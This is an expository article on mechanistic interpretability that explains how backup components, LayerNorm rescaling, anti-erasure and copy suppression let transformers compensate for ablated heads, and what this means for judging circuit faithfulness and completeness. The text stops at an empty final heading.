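# Backup mechanisms and the faithfulness of circuits found in neural networks

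## Circuits, ablation and the tests a circuit must pass

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers usually explain a behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. Most of the evidence for circuits comes from deleting a component, or replacing it with something simpler, and checking whether the behaviour gets worse.

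Backup mechanisms make ablation results harder to interpret. A backup is a component or route that can carry out a behaviour when the primary one is removed, so a network with backups may keep giving correct answers after the ablation. Researchers may then conclude that an important component does nothing, or that a replacement for it works when the replacement contributes nothing.

### The parts of a transformer

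The circuits in question come from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector. That vector is the first entry in a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its own output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

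zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where z is the stream at one token position, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP.

Information moves between tokens only in the attention block, which consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what it copies from them into the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

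After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with a term for each head and each MLP, as long as we hold fixed the factor that rescales the stream just before the unembedding. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given head added to a given token's score.

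### Indirect object identification

A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, picked the task partly because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

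They scored the model by its logit margin (they write "logit difference"), which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the competing name, here Mary's minus John's. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average margin of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. But the margin leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, and the right name gets a probability of only 49% on average. A circuit that accounts for the margin therefore explains the choice between two names, not the model's whole prediction. Raw margins also differ between papers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2.57 for the same model in its own set-up.

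Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph M, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and a circuit C as a subgraph of M. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads mark that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on and steer later heads away from John. Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes backup name-mover heads, which take over the copying when the regular ones are missing. To run C alone, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it but leave the MLPs in place, so their results for "the circuit alone" are for the 26 heads plus all the model's MLPs.

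### Three ways to delete a component

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something else to see what depends on it, and the choice of substitute matters. Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces the output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, and removing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. McGrath and colleagues draw on 15 alternative prompts because the effect varies considerably between substitutes.

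Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow task and ignore, for example, general grammar. The choice of reference inputs therefore determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This removes the names and the information that one of them repeats, but keeps the grammar. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information about repetition, since every such sentence repeats a name. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre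 is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, whereas swapping in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts that track the language.

Sometimes the choice of ablation method makes no difference. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt teach the model that 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. They traced the extra +1 in Google's Gemma-2 9B to a group of six heads and ablated them in three ways, replacing their outputs with zeros, with average outputs, or with the outputs from a matching prompt of ordinary sums. Each time, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0% and the model went back to ordinary addition on every test item. Any method would probably have detected an effect that complete, but smaller effects deserve more suspicion.

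### Direct and total effect

Suppose a researcher ablates a name-mover head in layer 9. The head's own term drops out of the sum. But layers 10 and 11 now read an altered stream, and what they add may change as well. McGrath and colleagues separate these consequences with the notation of causal inference, in which do(A = ã) means forcing component A to output ã. For an input x, and with π for the logit of the word of interest,

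total effect = π(x | do(A = ã)) − π(x)

direct effect = π(x | do(A = ã), all other components held at their original values) − π(x)

An ordinary ablation experiment measures a component's total effect. The direct effect is approximately the component's own term in the sum. Every change in the logits has to enter through some component's term, so the difference between the two effects equals the summed change in the later components' terms (again with the rescaling factor fixed).

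The direct and total effects of ablating a head can differ widely. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Mary", and the later heads together add 1.5 more after its ablation, the direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.5. Judging by the total effect alone would put the head's contribution at a quarter of what it is in the intact model. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. Almost all of the S-inhibition heads' influence on the output is indirect, because the name movers depend on them.

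Papers differ slightly in what they count as a direct effect. Wang and colleagues measure it with path patching, which freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLPs respond, so their figures include some effects through the MLPs that the definition above excludes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Here, F(C) is the average logit margin on IOI sentences when circuit C runs alone, F(M) is the full model's margin, and C ∖ K is C with a set of nodes K removed.

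Faithfulness requires that |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, be small. The 26-head circuit scores 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the incompleteness score |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit C. This means that the circuit and the model M must still agree after the same parts are removed from both. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test, so completeness is the stricter requirement.

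Minimality requires that for every node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. Each node must make a difference, at least when certain others are removed, which keeps unnecessary nodes out of the circuit.

A toy case from the same paper shows why the second test is needed. A model contains two routes, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the same job alone. Say the margin is 3 while at least one route is intact and 0 when both are broken. A researcher reports C₁ as the circuit. Run alone, it scores 3, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is perfect. Now let K be the whole of C₁. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, the worst possible. The model does use C₁, but a researcher who took it for the complete circuit would wrongly predict that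 breaking it reduces the model's margin to 0.

A circuit that includes both routes passes, because removing the same nodes now has the same effect on the circuit and the model. It is also minimal, but showing this requires the K in the third formula. Removing one node from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is running, so a test that removed each node on its own would reject every node in both routes. With C₂ already removed, deleting the same node takes the margin from 3 to 0.

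Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate and suggest thinking of backup heads the same way. Ablating components one at a time makes each input to the gate seem unimportant, because the other is still intact. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness keeps only one input to each OR gate. A search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to discard the other input.

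Chen and colleagues test completeness differently, by removing the circuit from the model and checking that performance on the task collapses. They do this because Wang and colleagues' test requires trying many subsets K, and too small a sample can mislead. The one-route circuit fails the removal test too, since C₂ still performs the task. But the two tests can give different results. When a behaviour needs two inputs at once, deleting either one breaks it, so a circuit that contains only half of the mechanism can pass the removal test. The word "completeness" is best kept for Wang and colleagues' original criterion.

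Sampling is a fair concern because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and both gave small incompleteness scores. They then used a greedy search for the worst subset and found some with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the full margin. They acknowledge that the circuit fails this hardest version of the test.

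They also scored a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup name movers and some heads that push against the right answer. It is more faithful than the fuller circuit, missing the full model's margin by only 0.1 rather than 0.46. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model kept its margin under deletions that greatly reduced the simpler circuit's. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search, so the fuller one's advantage shows only on the milder tests.

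Later work has found similar limits. Ye and colleagues tested their addition circuit against adapted versions of the three criteria. The circuit recovers 78.4% of the model's performance and is partially complete, and every head in it makes some difference. The team adds that the criteria are hard to satisfy together because each tends to constrain the others.

### Compensation with and without retraining

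The ablations described so far leave the model's weights fixed. If later heads compensate for an ablation, they do so within a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. The ablation changes the residual stream these heads read, so their outputs change too. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair when the change offsets the damage. Because the network has learned nothing, restoring the missing component makes it behave exactly as before.

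Fine-tuning a network after replacing a component allows a different kind of compensation, because it changes the weights, and an objective that rewards right answers does not specify how the network should produce them. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced the learned attention patterns of some heads with short symbolic programs and fine-tuned the result. In a model of about 8,000 parameters, fine-tuning restored the behaviour, but the network could produce it without the programs. Most of the evidence about compensation after retraining comes from this one paper by an independent researcher, and there is much less of it than there is for self-repair.

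A bypass is a route that gives the right answer without using the replacement. It may have existed before the fine-tuning, or the fine-tuning may have created it. Suppose someone replaces part of the IOI circuit, fine-tunes the model, and finds that it still ranks Mary above John. The answer may come from the replacement, an old bypass or a new one, and the margin between the two names can be identical in each case. On its own, this result shows only that the altered network as a whole can still do the task.

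## How an unmodified network makes up for a deleted component

Most of the basic findings about self-repair come from four studies published between 2022 and 2024. The studies used models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

### The backup name movers

The first known case came from the three name-mover heads of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce a name, these heads place an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy what they attend to, the team passed the residual stream at a name's position through a head's output weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For each of the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

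Each type of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together to check that they hadn't missed any. The margin fell by only 5%, although deleting these heads should have severely impaired the behaviour. They then searched the damaged model again for heads that write directly to the logits and found new ones. They named the eight with the largest influence "backup name movers".

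These eight heads behave in different ways in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to the repeated name and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The label "backup" therefore describes what the heads do after the ablation, but little of what they do before it.

In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the effect again while developing a method for finding hidden backups. They used four sets of 96 sentences, and zero ablation where Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28, or 11%. They also added up how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

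| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because the MLPs and token embeddings also contribute. Removing the name movers lowers the sum of the heads' contributions by 2.52. The eight documented backups restore 1.11 of this, and the other 133 heads restore 1.17 as their combined contribution shifts from against the right name to slightly in favour of it. The documented backups therefore supply only about half of the attention heads' compensation.

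To check that the backups' response affects the output, the team also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had added, so other components presumably adjusted in turn.

Comparing separate and joint ablations shows how much the backups can hide. Ablating the three name movers reduces the margin by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups reduces it by 0.30, so either group looks dispensable while the other is in place. Ablating all eleven heads at once reduces the margin by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by ablating the heads one at a time and adding the losses. For random sets of the same size, the joint and summed losses roughly agree. Even after the joint ablation, about half of the margin remains and the model still prefers the right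 name in 71% of the sentences, so other parts of the network can evidently do some of this work as well.

### The Hydra effect in factual recall

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which suggests that backups are not peculiar to a narrow task like IOI or a small model like GPT-2 small. They gave the model 1,209 prompts built from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. The model typically had to complete a sentence about the sport played by a named person, such as the baseball player Honus Wagner.

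In one study, researchers measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer on every prompt. They then ablated one layer at a time and measured the contributions of all the later layers again. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less.

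In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the attention layers' response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They acknowledged that the name is a little generous, because on average the network ends up worse off than before the ablation.

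They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers and comparing the total with the ablated layer's original contribution. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the repair was incomplete for every attention layer after the 13th of the model's 32.

The paper also reports that at layer 23, a straight line relating the layer's direct contribution to the later compensation explained 92% of the variance between prompts. This means the compensation was very predictable there, but it doesn't mean it was nearly complete. The straight-line relationship raises the question of whether backups switch on after a deletion or were already responding in proportion to the deleted component.

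Later attention layers accounted for much more of the repair when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. When the ablation was as late as layer 23, nearly all of the repair came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less than before.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are only a small part of the text a language model processes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual heads on general text. They began with Pythia-1B, an open research model, and a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They then extended the work to other sizes of Pythia, to GPT-2 and to Llama-7B.

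Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They measured self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. Since a typical head matters for few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens to which each head had contributed most.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed repair, so repair doesn't depend on a special task or on deleting a whole layer. But it was only partial, since ablating these heads still produced a small, noticeable loss on average.

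The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. When the same head was ablated, the network might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads, including head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed to predicting a token and how much ablating it worsened that prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% repair for all late heads, could fit the data.

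They found this fairly reassuring for circuit research, because finding a circuit mainly requires deciding which components belong in it, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Underestimating an important head by a third would rarely exclude it. The argument is weaker for borderline components and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as IOI. Removing all three name movers in IOI reduces the margin by 11%, although their direct contribution is nearly equal to the whole margin. The study also covers only heads' direct contributions to the logits, so it provides little evidence about heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which work almost entirely through other heads.

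### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from another head or neuron. LayerNorm is a normalisation step before the unembedding that divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. The direct effect of an ablation is calculated with S held fixed. In a real ablation S changes, and Rushing and Nanda found that it usually shrinks, which makes the remaining contributions to the stream larger after the division.

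The reason is geometric. Components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so deleting one of them shortens the stream. The substitute output usually points in an unrelated direction and doesn't restore the length. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges whatever the other components wrote. For a head with nothing after it except LayerNorm, the change in a token's logit is

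Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

where S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation and "logit" is the token's logit in the intact model.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head lowers the scale S from 10.2 to 10.0. Before scaling, the stream's score for the token is 102, of which the head supplies 5.1. Removing the head leaves 96.9, and dividing by the new scale gives a logit of 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale makes up for 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution.

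Rushing and Nanda measured how the LayerNorm scale S changed when they ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens to which the head contributed most. S shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The head is in the last layer, and in Pythia a layer's MLP reads the same input as its attention heads, so no attention head or MLP could respond to the ablation and any repair had to come from LayerNorm. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

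One paper estimates that, across models, LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The figure is rough. It covers only the 2% of tokens to which a head contributes most, and each token's percentage is capped between 0 and 100 because the raw values were often extreme. The paper suggests the figure may partly mean that LayerNorm repairs more than the whole contribution in about 30% of cases, and recommends treating it as a sign that the effect exists. In places the paper calls the figure a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct contribution.

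Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from fixed offsets, so it can make the model more confident but can't put a different token first. It also adds little to small margins. At the ratio in the example, a margin of 2.57 would gain about 0.05.

Gong and colleagues tested LayerNorm's role in the indirect object identification (IOI) task by fixing every LayerNorm scale in GPT-2 small at its value in the intact model. Ablating a backup name mover changed the output more once the name movers were removed, and 81% of this increase remained with the scales fixed, so LayerNorm doesn't explain most of it.

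### Erasure that stops when the signal is gone

Results for the MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' study suggested another mechanism. In the intact model, a late MLP may partly cancel what an earlier component wrote, which they call erasure. Deleting the earlier component leaves nothing to cancel, so the cancellation stops, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", and a later neuron responds to this signal by subtracting 1.4, so their combined contribution is 0.6. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron no longer receives the signal, and its −1.4 disappears too. The logit falls by only 0.6, although the head's direct contribution was 2.0. By the usual measure the network has repaired 1.4, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

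This works only if the neuron responds to the head. If an earlier component drove both separately, ablating the head would leave the neuron's −1.4 unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible for this repair in Pythia-160M. They ablated head 10.11, which sits just before the final MLP, and selected the 2% of tokens for which that MLP compensated most. On each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In the intact model, this neuron usually worked against the correct token, and it did so less after the ablation. Measuring only the whole MLP would have missed this erasure by individual neurons, because the layer as a whole nearly always favoured the correct token.

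A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of tokens.

They gave no overall percentage for anti-erasure because small changes in the set-up could have affected it a lot. Around 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed a little after an ablation, and many of these changes cancelled out. The gains of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair, so quoting those gains alone would exaggerate the neurons' role. McGrath and colleagues' layer-23 result, where nearly all the compensation came from MLPs, is the best indication that erasure can account for most of the repair,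 but it applies to whole layers in one model.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can produce the same kind of repair. Wang and colleagues found two "negative" name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to the correct name and lower its logit. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what these heads do on ordinary text.

In the researchers' example, "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. To measure how much of the head's behavior it explains, they deleted everything the head does except suppress words that the model was already predicting and that had appeared in the text. This reduced head preserved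 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output distribution.

In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit, though not enough to change the answer. After a researcher ablates the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured each downstream head's direct contribution to the margin before and after ablating the name movers. A head's share of the repair is its change divided by the sum of all the heads' changes. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%, almost entirely through copy suppression. These two negative heads are among the 133 "other" heads in Gong and colleagues' figures, and weaker suppression would help explain why that group moved so far towards the right name. The 39% isn't comparable with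 LayerNorm's 30%, which is a share of a head's contribution on general text.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts that token less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more. This self-repair preserves the suppression of a token, which shows that self-repair doesn't always favour the right answer.

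In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup name movers attend less to "Mary". When that output is removed, the backup name movers attend more to "Mary", and since they copy what they attend to, the logit for "Mary" rises. McDougall and colleagues inferred this mechanism from the weights connecting the heads.

It is less clear what the backups respond to. The team removed only the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit from what the backups read. Most of the backups barely changed, although one would expect them to respond to that part. They must be reading something else that the name movers write, and the paper doesn't establish what it is.

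### Why training might produce backups

Networks are not ablated in ordinary use, so it is odd that training would equip them to compensate for ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. A model that has to give good answers with parts missing would benefit from having backup components.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout, which is strong evidence against dropout as a general explanation for self-repair. Dropout might still strengthen backups in models that use it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout than in GPT-2, which seems to fit. But these Pythia models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate matrices to read input tokens and score output tokens, so the comparison can't isolate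 dropout's effect.

McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that weight updates during training occasionally break a component. Such "natural dropout" would favour networks that can tolerate the damage, even if the spare capacity has no use afterwards. They presented no direct evidence for this.

Much of the repair may also have no purpose. LayerNorm rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, whatever the model has learned. Copy suppression lowers prediction error in the intact model, and its contribution to repair could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads may form to curb overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers. In support of the first idea, removing the direct contribution of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, though they add that this effect could be incidental to why the head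 formed.

The LayerNorm result made Rushing and Nanda doubt their initial assumption that models repair themselves intentionally. An ablation can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and some apparent repair may just be odd behaviour caused by that state. They therefore advise against zero ablation, which distorts the length of the residual stream most.

Side effects of this kind don't readily explain why backup name movers start doing a job that other heads normally do. Rushing and Nanda favour a hypothesis called iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads may be able to move a name. The earliest one to detect that the name still needs moving does so, and writes a signal that the job is done. If a researcher deletes that head, the signal never appears, and a later head moves the name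 instead. The model would then have backups even if it was never trained to cope with damage.

Some of their experiments support this. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated, so they don't act only as backups. They also start moving names when researchers give them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. Some heads also seem to detect their own output. When Rushing and Nanda took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the head's own input, the head's direct contribution fell, as it would if the output signaled that the job was done. However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

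Some evidence also counts against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that the network doesn't repair previous-token heads, which pass on information about the preceding token, or induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. They had not tested this systematically. They suggest that a model may need these basic operations so often that it dedicates particular heads to them. Iterative inference also has difficulty explaining circuits with several dependent steps. In IOI, the name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads, which rely on earlier heads, and it is hard to see how a later layer could resume such a chain partway through.

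## Whether backups switch on or were already pushing back

Ablating one component can show that another compensates for it, but not what the other was doing beforehand. The backup may have been dormant until the ablation switched it on, which is how Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers. Or it may already have been opposing the primary component's signal, so that its opposition fades when the signal does. Anti-erasure and copy suppression both work this second way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general does too, whereas Rushing and Nanda had thought the process too noisy to have a single explanation.

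Deleting the primary component entirely can't show whether another component switches on or was already responding in proportion to the primary component's signal, because either kind would contribute more after the deletion. Distinguishing them requires weakening the signal in steps. A component that switches on should stay at its resting level at first and then jump, while one that responds in proportion should start to change as soon as the signal weakens.

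### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They found that each model's verdict depends heavily on one or two neurons, the "core". Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

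They then set the core to intermediate values, using the formula

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. The dose λ measures how much of the core's true-or-false signal remains. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, so the signal is inverted.

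Ordinary ablations also have a place on this scale. If a researcher sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the mean m is 2.5. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −1.67, which is more than a full inversion. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.67, so setting the neuron to zero strengthens its signal.

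Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But in these models, the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value when a neuron's two activations were close together. Resample ablation with statements from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the substitute comes from a statement of the same kind. Some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda saw might come from uncontrolled doses like these, although Ahmad and colleagues haven't tested that on ordinary text.

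### The contribution of a downstream neuron

To find out how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to the same dose λ on both statements of a pair. With the core held there, they replaced the later neuron's activation on one statement with its activation on the other and measured how far the margin fell. This fall, E(λ), is the neuron's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the neuron was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it.

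The core stays at the same dose in both measurements of the margin, so the damage from changing the core cancels out. E also measures a total effect, whereas most earlier studies of self-repair measured direct contributions to the logits, a method better suited to the last few layers.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. If γ is negative, the neuron is a counterweight, which contributes less to the right answer the stronger the core's signal is. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes some of the core's signal on to the output.

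Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, which promotes the word "false", is a counterweight. For true statements, the fitted values are own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399, so its fitted contribution is −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.80 in the intact model and −0.40 once the core's signal is gone. The neuron still opposes the right answer without that signal, but half as strongly. A researcher who saw only the rise of 0.40 might conclude that it had switched on as a backup.

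The fitted line and the measured contributions compare as follows:

| Dose λ | Fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (inverted) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At doses below −1, the core favours the wrong answer more strongly than it would on the partner statement. The neuron still pushes against the core, so it now supports the right answer. The measured contribution levels off at about 1.5 while the line keeps climbing, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

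### Results in four models

The study covered 81 downstream "directions", which include single neurons and similar units taken from the weights of attention heads and MLPs. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Each fit had three parameters: a slope and separate "own" values for true and false statements. The team fitted these to six averages, one for each kind of statement at doses of +1, 0 and −1. A close fit to so few points is weak evidence, so they kept the lines fixed and ran new experiments at doses of +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new averages with an R² ranging from 0.65 for Mistral to 0.91 for Llama, where 1 is perfect prediction. Large responses dominate these scores, but the line for one of Mistral's strongest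 counterweights predicted its responses no better than their average did.

The responses also varied greatly in size, so a neuron can follow the law closely and still contribute very little to the answer. With the core inverted, one neuron in Gemma provided 31% of the margin that remained on true statements, while the most responsive neuron in Llama provided 1.7%.

Instruction tuning didn't create these responses. When the team ran the same experiment on the four base models, which had only been pretrained, the neurons they checked responded the same way.

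Ahmad and colleagues also looked for the coupling in the weights. For each direction, they calculated how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random units in the same layer. Directions with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. Researchers can therefore use alignment to shortlist likely compensators before running any ablations.

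But the alignment score has no sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, so it's hard to say that the weights reveal the slope in particular.

Ahmad and colleagues audited three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling by the final normalisation layer explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% for LayerNorm, because replacing a component's signal with the opposite one doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, as deletion usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their bound doesn't apply to deletions. That weakens their claim to have found a single explanation, since rescaling is still a separate source of self-repair in the ablations most researchers run.

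### The IOI heads

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and each sentence was paired with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so changing the core can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by backup name mover 11.2 at −0.13. Five of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backup name movers followed the law, while the other two, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded. The experiment didn't delete the third name mover, 10.0, which was one of the counterweights, so it doesn't reproduce Wang and colleagues' deletion of all three.

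The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues found that 11.10 depends on the core largely through head 10.7. When they held 10.7, along with the core, at its value from the partner sentence, the response of 11.10 became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. The explanation is plausible, but the law becomes harder to refute if researchers can add another head to the core whenever a response is curved.

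"Following the law" was also a fairly loose standard. A head qualified if its slope was reliably different from zero and the curved part of its response was no larger than the straight part. The results depend heavily on the measurement from the intact model. Without that measurement, two of the later heads no longer passed the test for a reliable slope, and one head in layer 8, before the core, passed it.

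### How far the evidence goes

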